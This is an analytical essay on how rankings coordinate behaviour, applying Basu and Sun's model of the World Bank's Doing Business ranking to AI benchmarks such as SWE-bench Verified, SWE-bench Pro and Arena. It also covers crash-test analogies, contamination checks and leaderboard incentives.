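In their model, an investor earns more in a country with strong foundations, and more when other investors are there too. A railway is worth more in a country where someone else is building hotels. Suppose there are ten investors, and each earns 1 for every investor in the country, including themselves, plus 5 if the country is strong. An agency that doesn't know which countries are strong gives its only A rating to a weak one. If all ten invest there, each earns 10. An investor who moved alone to a strong country would earn only 1 + 5 = 6, so nobody leaves, and the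 country does well enough to make the rating look correct. The investors never find out that each would have earned 15 if the agency had picked a strong country.

Basu and Sun show that the same outcome can persist when some investors know which countries are strong. With these numbers it would persist even if all ten knew, because none could gain by leaving alone. There can also be a second equilibrium, in which four informed investors gather in the only strong country and earn 9 each, while the six who follow the rating earn 6 each. None of the four would gain by rejoining the six, because an investor who did so would earn only 7.

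The example can be applied to AI by treating the countries as fields of work and the investors as developers who benefit from one another's presence. Private knowledge alone would then not stop developers from following a bad ranking, but having few of them might. If the example had only three investors, each would gain 2 from investing with the other two rather than alone. A strong country offers a gain of 5, so a well-informed investor would leave the group for it. A few large developers could still depend on one another as much as ten small investors do, if each attracts many suppliers and engineers.

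Basu and Sun also allow for crowding, in which returns rise with the first few investors and then fall. The agency then serves investors best by giving several countries an A, enough for each to attract the ideal number of investors. For AI developers competing for the same customers, crowding could begin with the second company.

Basu and Sun tested the ranking's influence on 183 stock indexes in 89 economies between 2010 and 2019. A 1% rise in a country's Doing Business score went with an abnormal daily return of 2.4 percentage points, averaged over a period that ended three days after publication. The estimate fell to 1.2 when the period ended after five days, and to 0.2, too small to distinguish from zero, when it ended after ten. They chose a short period because a country's fundamentals could hardly change within it, and they read the result as a sign of coordination. But each report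 also contained new data about regulations, and investors might have reacted to those data without considering what other investors would do. The test therefore does not establish that this ranking was uninformative, although the model explains how an uninformative ranking could work.

In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) combined data on regulatory reforms with press coverage, an experiment on American portfolio managers and a case study of India. Governments changed their regulations in response to the public ranking, and some reorganised parts of their bureaucracies to rank higher. In India, several ministries worked for years to raise the country's rank, which went from 142nd in the report for 2015 to 63rd in the report for 2020. The government also had India's states ranked against one another.

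Governments know their own regulations better than the World Bank does, so here too the main effect is probably not informational. Doshi and colleagues describe simultaneous pressure from investors, voters and officials' concern for their reputation. These are all rewards for rank in a broad sense, and the study doesn't isolate any response to what other governments were expected to do. It does show that well-informed governments changed real policies to suit a published formula. Those changes could make countries more alike. Critics cited by Basu and Sun say the index sometimes led emerging economies to compete in cutting taxes.

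Some people tried to change the ranking itself. The World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 reports, and the firm found efforts to manipulate the data in favour of certain countries. Changes to China's data, for example, kept it at 78th in the 2018 report, when it would otherwise have been 85th. On 16 September 2021 the Bank announced that it was ending the ranking. Basu and Sun see the affair as a sign of how much the ranking mattered to the countries on it. In their theory, a country gains from a high rating even if the rating has no basis, so it has a reason to seek favours from the agency.

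None of this evidence tests whether people keep following a ranking after they stop believing it. The affair could have tested this with governments, but the Bank stopped publishing the ranking.

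## What AI developers did when a benchmark was declared unreliable

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of AI programming, no longer measured progress. Unlike the World Bank's ranking, the test stayed public, so developers could keep reporting their scores or stop. This episode is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, an event that outsiders can study as if someone had arranged it to test a theory.

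### A test of repairing software

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, tests whether AI systems can fix faults and add missing features in 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes from a report that a programmer later resolved. The system gets the report and the project's code from before the programmer's change, and has to write its own change. Automatic tests, which the system never sees, then check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else.

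Programmers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can reject others that work equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove problems with such faults. Working with the creators of SWE-bench, the company had 93 programmers examine 1,699 problems, with three judging each. It discarded any problem in which at least one of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and the company chose 500 from the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 33.2% of the 500, compared with 16% on the original test. OpenAI declared that the new version "supersedes" the older ones. It also warned that models trained on text from the internet had probably seen some of the problems.

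By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, but it had risen only 6 points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI also used one of its models to question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so their training data had included that material.

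The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI selected as hard, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole test. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the leader. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. Verified was still useful for telling a model at 33% from one at 80%, but it had become a poor guide to which of the leading models was better.

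OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed. Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had found signs that models had already seen Pro tasks too, but these were fewer and milder than for Verified.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew this recommendation. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%.

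A model that failed every broken task could score at most 66% to 73%, so the leader must have passed many of them. Some tests were so lax that they accepted incomplete repairs, but this was the main fault in only 4% to 9% of tasks. In other broken tasks, the leader must have met requirements that the instructions omitted or contradicted, perhaps because it guessed well or had seen the solution. This time OpenAI named no successor and said only that it hoped experienced programmers would write new tests.

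### What each motive predicts

Suppose Harrow has always reported its Verified score and now reads the February audit. Its response should depend on why it used the test.

| Reason for reporting a test | February: faults found, Pro recommended | July: faults found, no successor named |
|---|---|---|
| It is informative about quality | Drop Verified as soon as the audit is convincing | Drop Pro |
| Everyone else reports it | Keep Verified until others are expected to use Pro, then move with them | Keep Pro until a successor emerges |
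| A good score brings customers or investors | Report whichever test flatters the model or buyers ask for | The same |

In February, OpenAI announced that the old benchmark was unreliable and named Pro as its replacement on the same page. A developer who cared only about information might have moved to Pro because it seemed a better test, while one who wanted a common reference might have moved because it expected others to. It is hard to distinguish these two reasons using the February events alone. The July events are more useful for this because developers learned that Pro was unreliable but not which benchmark their rivals would use next.

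Developers can also report results from two tests at once with little extra effort. A developer like Harrow might keep publishing a score it considers almost worthless, so a test's continued appearance on release pages is weak evidence that anyone values it much.

### What developers reported

OpenAI had begun switching tests before its audit appeared. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) gave scores on both Verified and Pro but showed only Pro in its chart. *GPT‑5.2‑Codex* highlighted Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work through a computer's command line. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published 18 days before the audit, gave no Verified score. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also omitted it.

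The evidence about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is second-hand. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores* quotes Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, which included a SWE-bench Pro score.

| Date | Release or event | Verified | Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Not reported | 56.8% | 77.3% |
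| 23 February 2026 | OpenAI publishes its audit and recommends Pro | | | |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | Not reported | 57.7% | 75.1% |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Unknown | 64.3% | Unknown |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI withdraws its recommendation of Pro | | | |

This record covers OpenAI well, Anthropic thinly, and Google and other developers not at all. It also includes no releases after July, so it cannot show how developers responded when a test was no longer recommended and no replacement was recommended.

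OpenAI's behaviour fits the first prediction fairly well. It stopped reporting Verified scores before publicly asking others to, presumably because its engineers already knew about the faults. But it was already reporting Pro scores by then, so it always had a public coding test that rivals could also use. A developer that wanted a common reference would have done the same.

Other companies seem to have moved more slowly. Four days before the audit, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, described SWE-bench as one of the tests that AI companies "love to list" when they release models. Two months after the audit, Codesota's *SWE-bench* (2026), a page on a site that catalogues benchmarks, still described Verified scores as dominating companies' announcements. If that is right, most companies did not drop the test when they heard of its faults, and they did not move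 together once they had a successor. However, this is one site's impression rather than a count, and many developers will have released only one or two models in those two months.

Anthropic's footnote to its April scores supports the idea that developers kept using tests they knew to be faulty. The company had screened the "SWE-bench evals" for memorised problems, found some, and published its scores anyway. The plural "evals" suggests that it reported at least one version besides SWE-bench Pro, which may have been SWE-bench Verified.

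The recommendation can't fully explain Pro's spread either. In December 2025, OpenAI gave journalists Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 (52.0%) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (43.3%), according to the news report *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*. So someone had already run those models on the test two months before OpenAI asked other developers to adopt it.

The layout of OpenAI's release pages suggests a reward effect, since in both March and April OpenAI gave the less flattering test the less prominent place. In March, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than its predecessor on Pro but lower on Terminal-Bench, and OpenAI put Pro in the summary at the top and Terminal-Bench in a table further down. In April, GPT-5.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 by 5.7 points on Pro but led it by 13.3 on Terminal-Bench, and OpenAI put Terminal-Bench at the top and Pro further down. The April change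 may partly reflect growing doubts about Pro, because OpenAI warned about memorised problems in the same announcement, according to *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*. OpenAI also printed Anthropic's better Pro score beside its own.

This evidence covers what companies report, which may differ from what they build. Two developers that report scores on the same test can be compared and give up very little, so we would expect them to choose the same test even if they otherwise prefer to be different. Reporting the same test doesn't show that they trained their models for the same tasks. Even the memorised solutions don't show that a developer targeted the test, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training anyway.

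### Other reasons to keep a doubtful test

A developer may keep an old test to compare a new model with earlier ones. Harrow's customers know what last year's model scored on Verified, and changing tests would interrupt that series of scores. A faulty test can still serve this purpose if its faults affect both models equally, but the comparison is misleading if the newer model has seen more of the answers. Anthropic addressed this in its footnote, stating that Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when the suspect problems were left out.

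A company doesn't need a public test to compare a new model with its own past models. OpenAI also reports Expert-SWE, a private test of long programming tasks, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5%. No rival has a score on it, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*. Public tests let outsiders compare companies, and Verified was not the only one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models on Terminal-Bench, so Harrow could have dropped Verified without losing every comparison with its rivals.

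Buyers can also keep a test in use. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, industry and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. The interviewees used scores mainly to compare models, and more often to reject one than to choose one. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. If buyers treat a missing score like a low one, Harrow has reason to report Verified even if it thinks the test useless. This would be a reward effect, though it might depend on coordination among buyers, with each asking for the score because the others do. The interviews took place in September 2024, long before the audit. Interviewees in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions.

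OpenAI audited tests on which it also competed, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. A rival could reasonably suspect that OpenAI found faults most readily in tests it wasn't winning. In December 2025, OpenAI led the two rivals it named on Pro, the test it would soon recommend. Its score on Verified, which it would soon abandon, was 80.0%, below the best score of 80.9% that it cited in February. By the time it withdrew its support for Pro, it had trailed Anthropic on that test in at least one round of releases.

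There is also evidence that OpenAI acted in good faith. The first audit discredited the company's own selection of problems, and the second its own advice. OpenAI also published examples of both its own model and its rivals' models reproducing solutions. A sceptical rival could check these examples, whatever it thought of the timing.

The predictions assume that the audit changed what developers believed about the test. If Google's engineers didn't trust the audit, they could keep reporting Verified because they still thought it informative. If Anthropic's engineers had already found the same faults through their own screening, they learned little about the test from the audit but a good deal about what OpenAI would report next. An outsider who sees a company keep or drop a test cannot tell which of these happened.

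Organisations that don't sell models face fewer of these pressures, but they have also kept the tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, has a page titled *SWE-bench Verified* that labels the test "Flawed" but still gives results on 484 of its problems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, uses SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. CAIS explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it checked its evaluation setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4. Such a check works as long as both organisations run the same test, even if the test measures programming ability badly. Using the same test as others therefore has a benefit that doesn't depend on the test's quality, though probably a small one.

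### Why old tests keep their users

In a broader study, *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) compared 418 AI models with a registry of 248 benchmarks to examine how influence is spread among benchmark makers. Model-making had spread to more than 150 organisations by the end of 2024, but influence over benchmarks was much more concentrated.

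They gave each benchmark an authority score of

log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars),

where stars are marks of approval from programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. A benchmark with 1,000 citations and 5,000 stars would score about 9.0. They then divided each score among the institutions that had contributed to the benchmark. The Gini coefficient of the result, which is 0 if all institutions have equal authority and close to 1 if one has nearly all of it, was 0.89.

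This figure measures who makes the tests more than which tests developers follow. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many citations would raise the score in the example only from 9.0 to 11.3. A coefficient as high as 0.89 therefore probably reflects a few institutions that contributed to many benchmarks, rather than one benchmark with far more citations than the others. Citations are also a poor measure of developers' choices, because researchers cite tests they criticise as well as tests they use.

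Cebrian and colleagues also simulated the growth of benchmarks, assuming that a benchmark's past authority attracts further use. Influence became less concentrated when new benchmarks entered more often, although a rapid inflow of them could temporarily make it harder to coordinate on common tests. Stronger penalties for over-fitting (fitting a model too closely to a particular test) had little effect.

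An invented example shows how a discredited test could keep attracting most new users. Suppose 90 developers have used an old test and 10 have used a new one, and each newcomer picks a test with a probability proportional to its number of past users. The old test attracts 90% of newcomers on average. If an audit halves its appeal, it still attracts 45/(45 + 10), or 82%, at first. The new test would catch up after roughly 1,500 more newcomers had chosen between the two.

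Developers who chose a benchmark by what they expected others to use next, rather than by what others had used before, could all switch on the day someone named a successor. A sudden joint move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro would therefore suggest coordination, while a slow drift would suggest habit or reputation. OpenAI switched within a few months, but if Codesota is right about the other developers, the industry's move was closer to a slow drift.

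The simulation assumes that past authority attracts users, so it can't explain why. Developers might choose an established test because years of use have exposed its faults, because customers recognise its name, or because they expect rivals to report it. Any of these reasons would produce a few dominant benchmarks. Cebrian and colleagues call these benchmarks "coordination infrastructure", which fairly describes what they make possible but doesn't show why developers chose them.

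### A contest with a leaderboard

Contests let researchers observe more closely how competitors change course after seeing a ranking. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Entrants built AI agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in simulated situations, such as haggling over a price or agreeing on a pub. They wrote only the code around a language model, so richer teams couldn't win by paying for a stronger model.

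In the first phase, the organisers ran the agents in public scenarios and gave entrants feedback. Entrants watched the leaderboard and adjusted their strategies. The organisers then ranked the final agents in scenarios the entrants had not seen, and the best five played one another to decide the winner.

The adjustments show that competitors respond to a public ranking, but they are poor evidence of coordination. Entrants learned from a low ranking that their agent had performed badly (an information effect), and they also wanted to win (a reward effect). They had little to gain from matching one another, because in most scenarios their agents met characters written by the organisers, not rival entries. Only entrants who expected to reach the final had much reason to predict what the others would submit.

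A contest of this kind could separate the motives if the organisers varied how they showed entrants the scores. They could randomly assign teams to separate competitions and show every team the same set of scores. In some competitions each team would receive the scores privately, without knowing whether anyone else had them, while in the others all the teams would see them on a public leaderboard. If the prizes depended only on the unseen scenarios, the scores would give both groups the same information and the same prospect of a prize. The organisers could then compare the submitted code, which nobody outside an AI company can do with its training methods. More similar entries under the public leaderboard would be evidence of coordination, provided that the teams didn't also care about looking good on it.

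## How imitation, test preparation and genuine improvement are told apart

Suppose Linden publishes a training method, Harrow adopts it, and Harrow's next model climbs from fifth place to second within a few months of the publication. A critic might dismiss the rise as copying or as test preparation. These complaints need different evidence, because the first is about where Harrow got its method and the second is about what the method did to the model. Neither kind of evidence would show why Harrow adopted the method.

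### Good copies and bad originals

A copied method can raise quality, and an original one can raise only a score.

| | Raises quality | Raises only a score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Other developers take up reasoning training after OpenAI's o1 | A developer makes its model's answers as long and as full of lists as the leader's |
| Original | OpenAI develops o1 | A developer builds a special version of its model for a leaderboard and releases a different one |

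OpenAI released the first o1 model in September 2024, having used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models in mathematics and programming. Within six months DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had all released models that reasoned at length. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so its rivals could copy the idea more easily than the details of the method, and some of them may already have been working on something similar. Reasoning models also did well on contest problems written after their training, so their growing similarity was not a sign of test preparation.

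Real projects don't always fit into one category. Reasoning training works best on the kind of checkable tasks used in fixed tests, so part of a rise in scores may come from practice that helps little on other tasks.

### The untested side of a car

Crash tests are a simpler example, because a car has two sides that need the same protection. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. In the test, a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with only 25% of its width, so the crash largely bypasses the main front structure. The institute ran the test on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver. Thirteen manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of them earned a good rating.

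In 2016 engineers crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings they would have received for that passenger's side.

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
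| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. With their bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. But the Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical and still held up much worse on the passenger's side, so inspecting the design would not have been enough to reveal every weak passenger's side.

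The driver's protection was still real, since a driver in a RAV4 was safer in this kind of crash. The institute had also encouraged manufacturers to begin with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. A gap between the two sides doesn't always show that a manufacturer neglected the passenger. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals may strengthen the driver's side of any car, and The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) notes that a solution for the left may not work on the right. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but the car missed a good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags.

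A second check makes it more likely that the explanation is manufacturers' attention to the test. Engineers also crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in an older test, which covers 40% of the car's width, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the side where American passengers sit. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to strengthen both sides against it. Two cars are a small sample, but the RAV4 did badly only in the small overlap test on the passenger's side, where nobody had been running it.

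The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017. FenderBender (2018) reports that five of seven newly rated small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating in April 2018, and that the institute's highest award now required at least an acceptable one. Manufacturers now had a reason to design for the passenger's side, so it could no longer serve as the untested side.

Preparing for a test can still bring large benefits. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that 20 small SUVs, all with good ratings on the institute's original side-crash test, varied widely in performance on a more severe version. Yet a study of ten years of real crashes had linked good ratings on the original test to a 70% lower risk of death for drivers hit on their own side, compared with poor ratings. Few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence about outcomes for users.

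To apply the same check to an AI system, an evaluator needs a task similar enough to the tested one that real improvement should carry over, but that the developer had no special reason to prepare for. If Harrow's score rose on a test of repairing Python programs, the evaluator could have it repair programs in a less common language. Writing poetry would be a poor choice, because getting better at programming may not improve it.

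### New questions

A model may also have seen a test's questions or answers in training, as happened with SWE-bench. Evaluators can rule this out by using secret questions or ones written after training ended.

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score on them proves little. Testing both the developer's latest model and its previous one on the new questions gives a better comparison. Suppose Harrow's score on a public test rises from 68% to 80%, but on new questions its old model scores 61% and its new one 64%. Only 3 of the 12 points seem to carry over. With 200 new questions, however, the margin of error on the 3-point gain is almost 10 points, so the true gain could still be the full 12. With 2,000 questions the margin is about 3 points, which rules that out.

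Developers can also search their training material for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning. Outsiders can't repeat such a search without the training data, and *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models come with no public figures on overlap between training and test data.

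Secret questions also stop being secret if the evaluator sends them to a model on its developer's servers, because the developer then has a copy, whether or not it uses the questions.

Testing a model on new questions does not detect practice on the test's format. A model that has never seen the test's questions may have trained on a hundred thousand others in the same format, and it will do just as well on new questions of that kind.

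### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how developers prepare models for benchmarks. Some add questions and answers to their pre-training data, and others choose the mixture of data that raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this misconduct and doubt that anyone could prevent it, so they propose giving every model the same preparation before the test. They compare the practice to altitude training. Runners accustomed to high altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, but the organisers didn't ban altitude training afterwards, and it became a normal way to prepare.

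Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models that had only been pre-trained. Among models pre-trained with the same computing power, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The difference fell to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

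The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead artificially by giving practice to copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, but the lead disappeared when both groups received further practice.

Changing the question format showed what the newer models were better at. An evaluator can list the possible answers and ask the model to pick one, as MMLU does, or show only the question and measure which answer the model gives the highest probability. The next table gives the difference between newer and older models with each method. ARC tests school science, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

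| Test | Options not shown | Options shown | Options shown, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 1 point | 7 points | Under 1 point |
| ARC | About 0 | 12 points | About 1 point |
| HellaSwag | About 1 point | 11 points | About 1 point |

The newer models had become better at choosing from a list. They did not lead when the options were hidden, as they should have if they had memorised the answers to MMLU or known more.

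The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on six hundred thousand problems probably teaches a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test, so the older models may have caught up by gaining mathematical ability the newer ones already had. Comparing models after equal practice is most useful to a buyer who plans to adapt one. A school that wants a mathematics tutor and won't train it further would still do better with a newer model.

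Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Apart from ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of pairs without the method and 88% with it.

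The practice doesn't seem to have created this order. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted articles and other text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Among models with only pre-training, the ranking on this task agreed closely with the rankings after practice (average tau 0.78). The agreement was weaker among models with post-training (0.51).

Their result complicates the comparison of capability profiles, because a single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before equal practice and 86% after it. Harrow and Linden could appear to specialise because they had prepared for different tests, even if their models had much the same potential. But equal practice might also remove a real speciality that customers value. Zhang and colleagues studied models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a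 model). Equal practice isn't always possible, because companies that keep their models closed don't always let outsiders train them, and many benchmarks lack practice material.

### Why preparation can go on without end

Equal practice would also change what developers gain by preparing. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) describes a game in which a leaderboard's operator decides how much practice to give every model, and the developers then choose how much extra preparation to do. The developers know how capable all the models are, but the operator doesn't. Each developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its extra preparation.

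Chen and colleagues assume that more capable models score higher after the same preparation, that preparation has diminishing returns, and that catching up doesn't get easier for a weaker model as the target score rises. They also assume that ties go to the more capable model. They prove that if the developers settle on fixed amounts of preparation, those amounts must all be zero, and the ranking must match capability. The developer in last place gains nothing from preparation that leaves it last, so it stops. The next developer up can then stay ahead without any preparation, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer above it.

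But stopping is stable only if no developer can profit by overtaking the one above it. For every rank *r* below the first, it must be true that

*c*(*e*ᵣ) ≥ *R*ᵣ₋₁ − *R*ᵣ,

where *e*ᵣ is the preparation needed to overtake the next model up, *c*(*e*ᵣ) is its cost, and *R*ᵣ is the reward for rank *r*. If overtaking costs less than the extra reward at even one rank, the game has no equilibrium in fixed amounts of preparation.

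Suppose Linden's model would score 11 without preparation and Harrow's would score 10. Each extra point costs 1, first place is worth 3 more than second, and Linden wins ties. If neither company prepares, Harrow can take first place by spending slightly more than 1. Linden can then retake it by adding a fraction of a point. They keep overtaking each other until Linden has added 2 points, when Harrow would have to spend more than 3 to get ahead. Harrow then stops preparing. Linden no longer needs its 2 points, so it stops too, and Harrow can start again.

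This is a reward effect, because both companies prepare for the same test but gain nothing from being alike. It is most likely when scores are close, because a small improvement is then enough to overtake a rival. In such a contest, a rise of one or two places is weak evidence of quality, since the same two models could swap places repeatedly.

Giving every model equal practice on a test makes it harder for one to overtake another through extra practice, because a model that has already practised a lot gains little from more. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect for five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without equal practice, 18 more training steps of eight examples each for one of the models would have changed the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668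 more steps, or about 3.1 million examples.

The second figure is an extrapolation. Chen and colleagues fitted curves to training runs of up to 3,000 steps and extended them more than a hundredfold. The models also came from one family and ranged from half a billion to 14 billion parameters. Two rival companies' best models might be much closer in capability, which would make overtaking easier. A developer might also raise its score by some means other than more of the same practice. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

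### Copied answers and copied reasoning

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) showed how easily people can mistake a copied style for ability. Several groups had trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and believed that the results came close to ChatGPT itself. Gudibande and colleagues trained their own copies, which picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, the copies had gained little or nothing from the training, except on tasks that resembled their training examples.

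Later work on distillation found that copying can transfer real ability. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version learned to imitate step-by-step solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, and solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest. The other learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning, and solved 47.0%.

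These scores are the developer's own and come from a public contest, so memorised problems could have raised both. But the two versions started from the same model, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The 2023 copies had learned mostly from short answers, while DeepSeek's learned from full chains of reasoning, after DeepSeek had removed many of the faulty ones. Together, the two results suggest that the material a developer copies matters more than the fact that it copied.

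Gudibande and colleagues detected the problem by comparing human ratings with scores on tests that have right answers. This comparison works less well for qualities that have no answer key, such as tact and clarity. If raters prefer a new model's explanations but its mathematics scores stay the same, the model may still explain things better.

### When visitors vote

On Arena, style can affect the rating directly. Willison says features such as bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well there. The Decoder reports one user's complaint that Claude 3.5 was among the strongest models for everyday work but ranked much lower on Arena. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that votes partly reward presentation.

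In 2024 Arena's researchers introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the log-odds that a voter prefers A to B become

*a* − *b* + γ × (difference in style),

where the software estimates γ from all the votes. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.20 of this. The remaining 0.21 means that A would win about 55% of the time if the answers had the same style. Its lead falls from 70 points to about 36.

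The correction for style covers only measured features, so it may miss flattery or a confident tone. It can also remove real quality when a longer answer is better because it explains an important exception, since it treats part of that advantage as style.

Private testing on Arena also lets a developer choose the variant that voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 variants in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies could decline to publish the scores of the variants they did not choose.

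Some of the chosen variant's advantage is luck. If 27 identical variants received 2,000 votes each, the typical error in a rating would be about 8 points, and the luckiest variant would appear about 16 points better than it was. Another 18,000 votes for that variant would reduce the false gain to less than 2 points. This supports LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which argued that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. But variants usually differ, and a company that picks the one with the most appealing style keeps that advantage however many people vote, because the votes correctly measure what visitors like.

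In April 2025, Meta reached second place on Arena's leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower when Arena tested it, so the high rank was evidence about a model that customers couldn't download. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that September, the leaderboard lists only models that are generally available.

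Arena disputed much of the criticism, calling the researchers' account misleading and saying it had designed its rules to stop companies from reporting only their highest score, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. It also promised to state explicitly that every company may test several variants. Letting every company do this makes the contest fairer, but it doesn't make the chosen variant's rating a better measure of quality. Several of Singh's co-authors disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every variant's score and limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three.

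Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models with freely available weights together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses the same kind of question as Arena, so this result doesn't show whether the model had become more useful or had only learned the tastes of Arena's visitors. A test of unrelated professional work would help to distinguish the two.

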